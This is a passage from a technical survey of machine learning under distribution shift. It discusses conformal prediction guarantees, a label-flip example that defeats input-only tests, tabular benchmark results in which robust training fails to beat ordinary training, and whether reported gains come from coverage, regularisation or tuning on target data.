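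Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, extend the guarantee to shifts in the joint distribution. They allow every score to move by at most ρ, except for a share β of the mass, which may move anywhere. With β = 0, this is a type-∞ Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. For a permitted miss rate α, the new threshold is

(score at level 1 − α + β) + ρ,

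and the probability that the set contains the true label is at least ⌈n(1 − α + β)⌉/(n + 1) − β, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, this is 89.9%.

Suppose the threshold without a shift is 3, so the set contains every label whose probability is at least 5%. A radius of 1 lowers this cutoff to 1.8% and a radius of 2 lowers it to 0.7%, so the set takes in more labels. The share β instead raises the level, from 90% to 95% if β is 0.05. Once β reaches α, no finite threshold covers the worst case, and the only safe set contains every label.

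Covering an ordinary type-1 ball adds more to the threshold than covering a type-∞ ball of the same radius. If the scores move by ρ on average, at most a fraction ρ/t of them move by more than t, so the formula applies with t as the radius and β = ρ/t. For ρ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, t has to be above 0.2 to keep β below α. Covering the type-1 ball this way therefore adds more than 0.2 to the threshold, compared with 0.02 for the type-∞ ball.

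Shifting an input can change its score by up to the score's Lipschitz constant times the distance moved. Aolaritei and colleagues found this constant too loose for their networks and used a factor of 2 instead. Coverage stayed at or above 90% in all their tests with simulated noise and wrong labels, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a factor chosen by experiment. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, suitable values of ρ and β gave 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 possible labels per set. They chose these values using results on the labelled target data and left automatic estimation to future work.

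The guarantee averages over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample may give lower coverage. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) addresses this for type-∞ shifts by adding ρ and an allowance for sampling error to the usual threshold. The sample then gives the promised coverage with a chosen probability. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold to plan safely in changed environments.

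Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, try to reduce the effect of the shift instead of covering the worst case. They bound the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance between scores, and split it into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed label probabilities. A method that sees only unlabelled target inputs can't detect the second part. Their training method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2% on six datasets, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach.

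### The same inputs with every label flipped

Suppose a model has a source error of 2%, and a target hospital has the same distribution of scans but the opposite label on each one. The model's target error is then 98%. For the conformal row, suppose also that the model always gives its preferred label a probability of 99%.

| Method | What it tests | Result on the flipped target |
|---|---|---|
| Testable learning | Inputs | Accepts with probability at least 1 − δ |
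| Learning with rejection | Inputs | Rejects almost nothing |
| Disagreement bound | Inputs | Reports an error of about 2%, plus the sampling term |
| Conformal prediction, no allowance for shift | Neither | Sets contain the true label 2% of the time |

In testable learning, this result follows from completeness, which requires the learner to accept when the inputs match. Klivans and colleagues use the same flipped target to prove that the guaranteed error must grow in proportion to λ. Here λ is 1, so the version of their guarantee that allows for λ is true but vacuous. The version for perfect classifiers doesn't apply, but the learner can't detect this from its data.

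Rejectron searches for a classifier that agrees with the model on the source and disagrees with it on the target. When the two domains have the same input distribution, no classifier can do both, apart from sampling error. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly assume that the labelling rule stays the same. The critic fails for the same reason, because it disagrees with the model equally often on both domains. A better training loss, such as the one from Marchant and colleagues, can't change this. Mishra and Liu's overlap assumption is also false here, because the domains overlap completely and yet the true labels disagree with the model far more often on the target.

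Conformal prediction can cover the flipped target if the developer allows for a large enough shift. The true label's score rises from 0.01 to 4.6 on most scans, so ρ has to be about 4.6, and every prediction set then contains both labels. No other method could do much better, because any rule with 90% coverage on both the source and the flipped target must return both labels for at least 80% of scans.

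Detecting the flip requires target labels, though not many. If the model's error were still 2%, it would get two randomly chosen cases both wrong only once in 2,500 tries, but at the flipped hospital it gets both wrong 96% of the time.

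## What do experiments on real shifts show?

On tabular data, such as census records and company databases, robust training has so far done no better than ordinary training. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a broad comparison of 45 methods on 172 pairs of source and target domains from eight datasets. The comparison covers 90,000 combinations of method and settings. The type of model and the choice of settings affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did.

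The study grew out of *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested 22 methods on five datasets and examined how much of each drop in accuracy came from changed inputs and how much from changed labels.

### Separating input shift from label shift

To split the drop, Liu and colleagues used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). It compares the two domains on a shared input distribution, which gives a lot of weight only to inputs that are common in both. If p and q are the densities of the source and target inputs, the shared density is proportional to pq/(p + q). The change in a model's loss from source to target is then the sum of three steps:

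1. Change the inputs from the source distribution to the shared one, keeping the source's label probabilities.
2. Change the label probabilities to the target's, keeping the shared inputs.
3. Change the inputs from the shared distribution to the target's.

Step 2 measures the effect of conditional shift, and the other two measure the effect of changed inputs.

For example, suppose 80% of the source patients are young and 80% of the target patients are old. A model's error on young patients is 5% in both domains, but on old patients it is 15% in the source and 25% in the target. The total error rises from 7% to 21%. The shared distribution is half young and half old, so the three steps add 3, 5 and 6 points, and the method attributes 5 of the 14 points to changed labels. This share depends on the weighting. With the target's mix of patients, the changed labels would account for 8 points, because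 they raise the error by 10 points among 80% of the patients. The method also needs target labels, so it can only explain a failure after it happens.

The table shows the seven settings that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. The accuracy drop is given in percentage points for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy, across all methods and configurations, that source accuracy explains. The last column shows how the robust methods compared with the others on the target.

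| Task and shift | Drop | Due to changed labels (%) | R² | Robust methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 | 0.51 | Competitive |
| High income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 | 0.19 | Behind |
| Recent change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82 | 0.37 | Competitive |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 | 0.38 | Behind |
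| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60 | 0.04 | Behind |
| Public health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13 | 0.75 | Behind |
| High income in California, mostly young to mostly older | 11.2 | 0 | 0.84 | Competitive |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially, by resampling the data, because changed labels dominated nearly all the natural shifts. Among pairs of domains where performance dropped by more than 8 points, changed labels caused most of the drop in either 80% or 87% of cases (the paper gives both figures).

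Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason. Their income data did not record how well people speak English, which may affect earnings differently in California and Puerto Rico. Adding this variable significantly improved the target accuracy of all 22 methods, but it made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota. Whether a shift counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which variables the dataset contains, and a developer may not know which one is missing.

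The low R² values also make it harder to choose a model. If source accuracy explains only 4% of the variation in target accuracy, as in the accident data, the configuration that does best on held-out source data may do badly on the target.

### Do the failures match the theory?

The theory explains some of these results, but the 2023 experiments did not test Wasserstein training. All five robust methods guard against reweighted versions of the training data. CVaR minimises the average loss on the share of examples with the highest loss, such as the top 20%. Another method uses a ball based on the χ² divergence, which is an f-divergence. Two more are versions of these designed to ignore outliers, and the fifth is GroupDRO, described earlier.

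For the zero-one loss, CVaR ranks models the same way as ordinary training error. If a model makes errors on 10% of the examples, its error on the 20% with the highest loss is 50%, and making fewer errors lowers both numbers. As explained earlier, the same is true of f-divergence balls, and under suitable assumptions robust training with a surrogate loss can return the ordinary classifier. So theory gives little reason to expect large gains from CVaR or the χ² ball.

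The table does not support blaming the failures on changed labels. The robust methods were competitive on the taxi data, where changed labels caused the whole performance drop, but fell behind on the New York insurance data, where changed labels caused only 13% of the drop. Seven settings are too few to rule out a connection, but something else must matter too.

One possible explanation is the type of model. Liu and colleagues used a plain neural network for the CVaR, χ² and GroupDRO methods, while many of the competing methods used XGBoost. A robust method could therefore lose to a tree-based one even if its uncertainty set was well chosen. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes a later stage of the project, which tested this by comparing 10,000 robust models that varied in model type, distance and radius. The type of model mattered most, and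 the effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent across tasks.

Namkoong also compares the worst-case distributions from robust training with data from real US states. For a robust model trained on California data, the worst-case distribution did not resemble the real target states, and the model's accuracy was low even in California. This fits the earlier point that a ball may contain many distributions that no real process would produce.

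In another experiment, Namkoong's team trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler ball. On the public insurance task, performance improved in the worst of the 50 target states, but overall performance across the target states fell a lot. A developer who has to guarantee a minimum level everywhere might accept this, but one who is moving the model to a single known state probably wouldn't.

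Narrowing the uncertainty set may help if the developer knows which features to let vary. Namkoong's team trained income models on people under 25 and tested them on older people. They let the adversary change only the features whose distributions differed most between age groups, using both Wasserstein balls and another kind of uncertainty set. With these restricted sets, performance varied a lot with the choice of features, as the certificates did in the earlier scanner example. But finding the features that differ requires data from the older groups, which a developer facing an unseen domain would not have.

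Outliers are a more ordinary cause of failure. *DORO* (2021) concludes from experiments that added outliers to the training data or removed them that outliers lower the performance of robust training and make it unstable. Robust training gives more weight to examples with a high loss, and mislabelled examples usually have a high loss. If 1% of examples are mislabelled and a CVaR method trains on the 5% with the highest loss, mislabelled examples can make up a fifth of those it trains on.

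### Comparisons with ERM on other benchmarks

The best-known comparison for unseen domains is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021. It tested specialised methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best of them. The earlier lower bound on training domains was meant to explain this result. DomainBed also used several rules for choosing a method's settings, because a method can look much better if its developers choose its settings using data from the target domain.

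*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare. Methods designed for robustness reduced the gap between source and target accuracy, but they also lowered source accuracy. A model with a smaller gap can still be less accurate on the target. For example, if one model's accuracy falls from 85% to 75% and another's falls from 76% to 74%, the second has the smaller gap but the lower target accuracy.

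Several studies suggest that using a better ordinary model helps at least as much as training with a robust objective. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets. Tree-based methods performed well on population subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

More recent results show that the advantage of trees is not consistent. The table gives worst-group scores on two datasets from *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), and the average over all five in the paper. TabICL is a foundation model for tabular data.

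| Model | Adult | Bank | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network (ERM) | 45.3 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost | 52.6 | 33.9 | 46.0 |
| TabICL | 51.2 | 40.4 | 47.5 |

XGBoost was 7 points better than the plain network on one dataset and 8 points worse on the other. Even TabICL, the best of the three models, did far worse on its worst group than on average. Its mean score over all five datasets was 73.6.

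Causal methods have had similar trouble. If a label depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, other changes should not affect a model that uses only those causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found no such advantage on the many tabular datasets it examined. The paper notes that this doesn't contradict the theory, whose assumptions are unlikely to hold for such data. Likewise, a poor benchmark result doesn't refute a Wasserstein guarantee, because the target may have been outside the ball.

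### Where robust methods have helped

Wasserstein robust methods can do much better than alternatives when the shift is of the assumed kind and its size is known. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies how to choose sites for an experiment when researchers can run it at only a few and want the results to apply to a different population. It does not train a prediction model for the target. The table shows the average absolute bias, in test-score points, of estimates from sites chosen by a Wasserstein method and by an earlier method from Olea and colleagues, in a simulation where the inputs drift.

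| Size of the shift | Wasserstein method | Olea and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 8.97 |

Without a shift, the Wasserstein method was slightly worse than the other method. With the largest shift, its bias was less than a third as large. But the simulation gave it the correct size of the shift, which the paper acknowledges is an advantage. The paper leaves tests with an incorrect shift size, and with other kinds of shift, to future work.

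Robust training has also worked when developers could describe the possible shifts in terms of known groups. Suppose a model has an error of 3% on a group that makes up 95% of the source and 40% on the remaining group. Its overall error is about 5% on the source, but 21.5% on a target with equal numbers from each group. GroupDRO minimises the larger of the two group errors. If only the proportions change, the target error can't exceed that larger error, apart from sampling error.

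Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group-robust training improved accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only once they increased regularisation. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings its training loss close to zero in every group. The group-robust objective then has almost nothing left to improve, even if the network does badly on new cases from one group. A Wasserstein ball doesn't have quite the same problem, because the adversary can also move the inputs, so models that fit the training data perfectly can still differ in their worst-case loss.

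Robust training doesn't always require knowing the groups in advance. Namkoong describes an earlier study of an auto-complete service where robust training kept performance more uniform across users over time. Namkoong thinks robust methods are useful in practice when a simple model can describe the real shifts, as with demographic groups.

For images, the results for Wasserstein methods described earlier are mixed. Robust training lowered accuracy in Mehra and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues' method raised accuracy a lot on the bird photographs but only slightly on the coloured digits.

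### Coverage, regularisation or tuning?

A gain from robust training does not show that the ball covered the shift. The gain may also come from ordinary regularisation, which reduces overfitting to the source sample, or from developers using target data to choose the settings. These explanations predict different results in a fair comparison, where ERM gets the same number of configurations and the same data for choosing among them.

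| Explanation | If there is no shift | If the source sample is very large | If settings are chosen on source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball covers the shift | No gain, or a small loss | The gain remains | The gain remains only if the radius is still suitable |
| Regularisation | The gain remains | The gain shrinks | The gain remains |
| Tuning on target data | Little or no gain | The gain remains | The gain disappears |

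If robust training beats unregularised ERM, the comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from the Wasserstein ball covering the shifted distribution or from regularisation. For logistic regression with fixed labels, Wasserstein training is the same as ERM with a penalty on the size of the weights, so ERM tuned over the same penalty values produces the same model. The ball may still explain why the penalty helps under a shift, and it adds a certificate, but it doesn't improve the trained model. For other models, the fair comparison is still with ERM whose regularisation has been tuned just as carefully.

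Li and colleagues also separate coverage from regularisation in their bound on excess target loss. But the methods in their inventory simulations had partial information about the shift, so the simulations tested how well the methods used it.

The gain in the site-selection results seems to come from coverage, because it appears only when there is a shift. The results can't show whether the gain would remain if the developer had to estimate the radius without target data.

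On the bird photographs, Kim and colleagues reported a gain of almost 39 points, of which tuning on target labels explains only about 4. Their results don't show how much of the rest came from the Wasserstein ball, the averaged labelling rules or regularisation.

Tuning mattered much more in the tabular experiments. Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each method for each pair of domains and normally chose the one that performed best on held-out source data. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, choosing by performance on source subgroups made no significant difference, but choosing on labelled data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both the robust methods and the tree-based ones.

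Choosing settings on target data helps most when a method is sensitive to its settings. Suppose every ERM configuration has a target accuracy between 74% and 76%, while a robust method's configurations range from 60% to 78%. Choosing on source data might give 75% for ERM and 68% for the robust method. Choosing on plenty of target data would give 76% for ERM and 78% for the robust method. The robust method now looks better, but a developer with no target labels would have been better off with ERM. The robust methods tested by Liu and colleagues were very sensitive to their settings.

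To separate all three explanations, researchers would need to choose the settings without target data, tune ERM's regularisation equally well, and vary both the source sample size and the size of the shift, including no shift. The site-selection simulation varied the shift but supplied its true size. The Puerto Rico comparison varied the data used for tuning but not the size of the shift.

### What a few target labels add

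Target labels can also be used for training. Liu and colleagues looked for groups of people whose label probabilities differed most between California and Puerto Rico, and found them among college graduates in business and education jobs. With five ordinary methods, adding 250 labelled people from such a group improved target accuracy more than adding 250 drawn from the whole target. Finding the group already required labelled target data, so the experiment mainly shows where collecting more is useful.

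Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, assume that no method can generalise to a completely unknown domain, and look for models that adapt quickly once some labels are available. They write each table row as text and use a large language model to turn it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Smaller models then learn to predict the label from the embedding.

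The experiments covered 7,650 pairs of domains and 261,000 configurations of 22 methods. Without target labels, the embeddings improved robustness only inconsistently, but models trained on them adapted well with as few as 32 labelled target examples.

Thirty-two labels are far too few for a precise guarantee. If a developer sets them all aside for testing, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that a fixed model's true error is within about 24 percentage points of its observed error. If the developer uses them all for training, none are left to test the adapted model. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 740 labels not used for training or choosing the settings.
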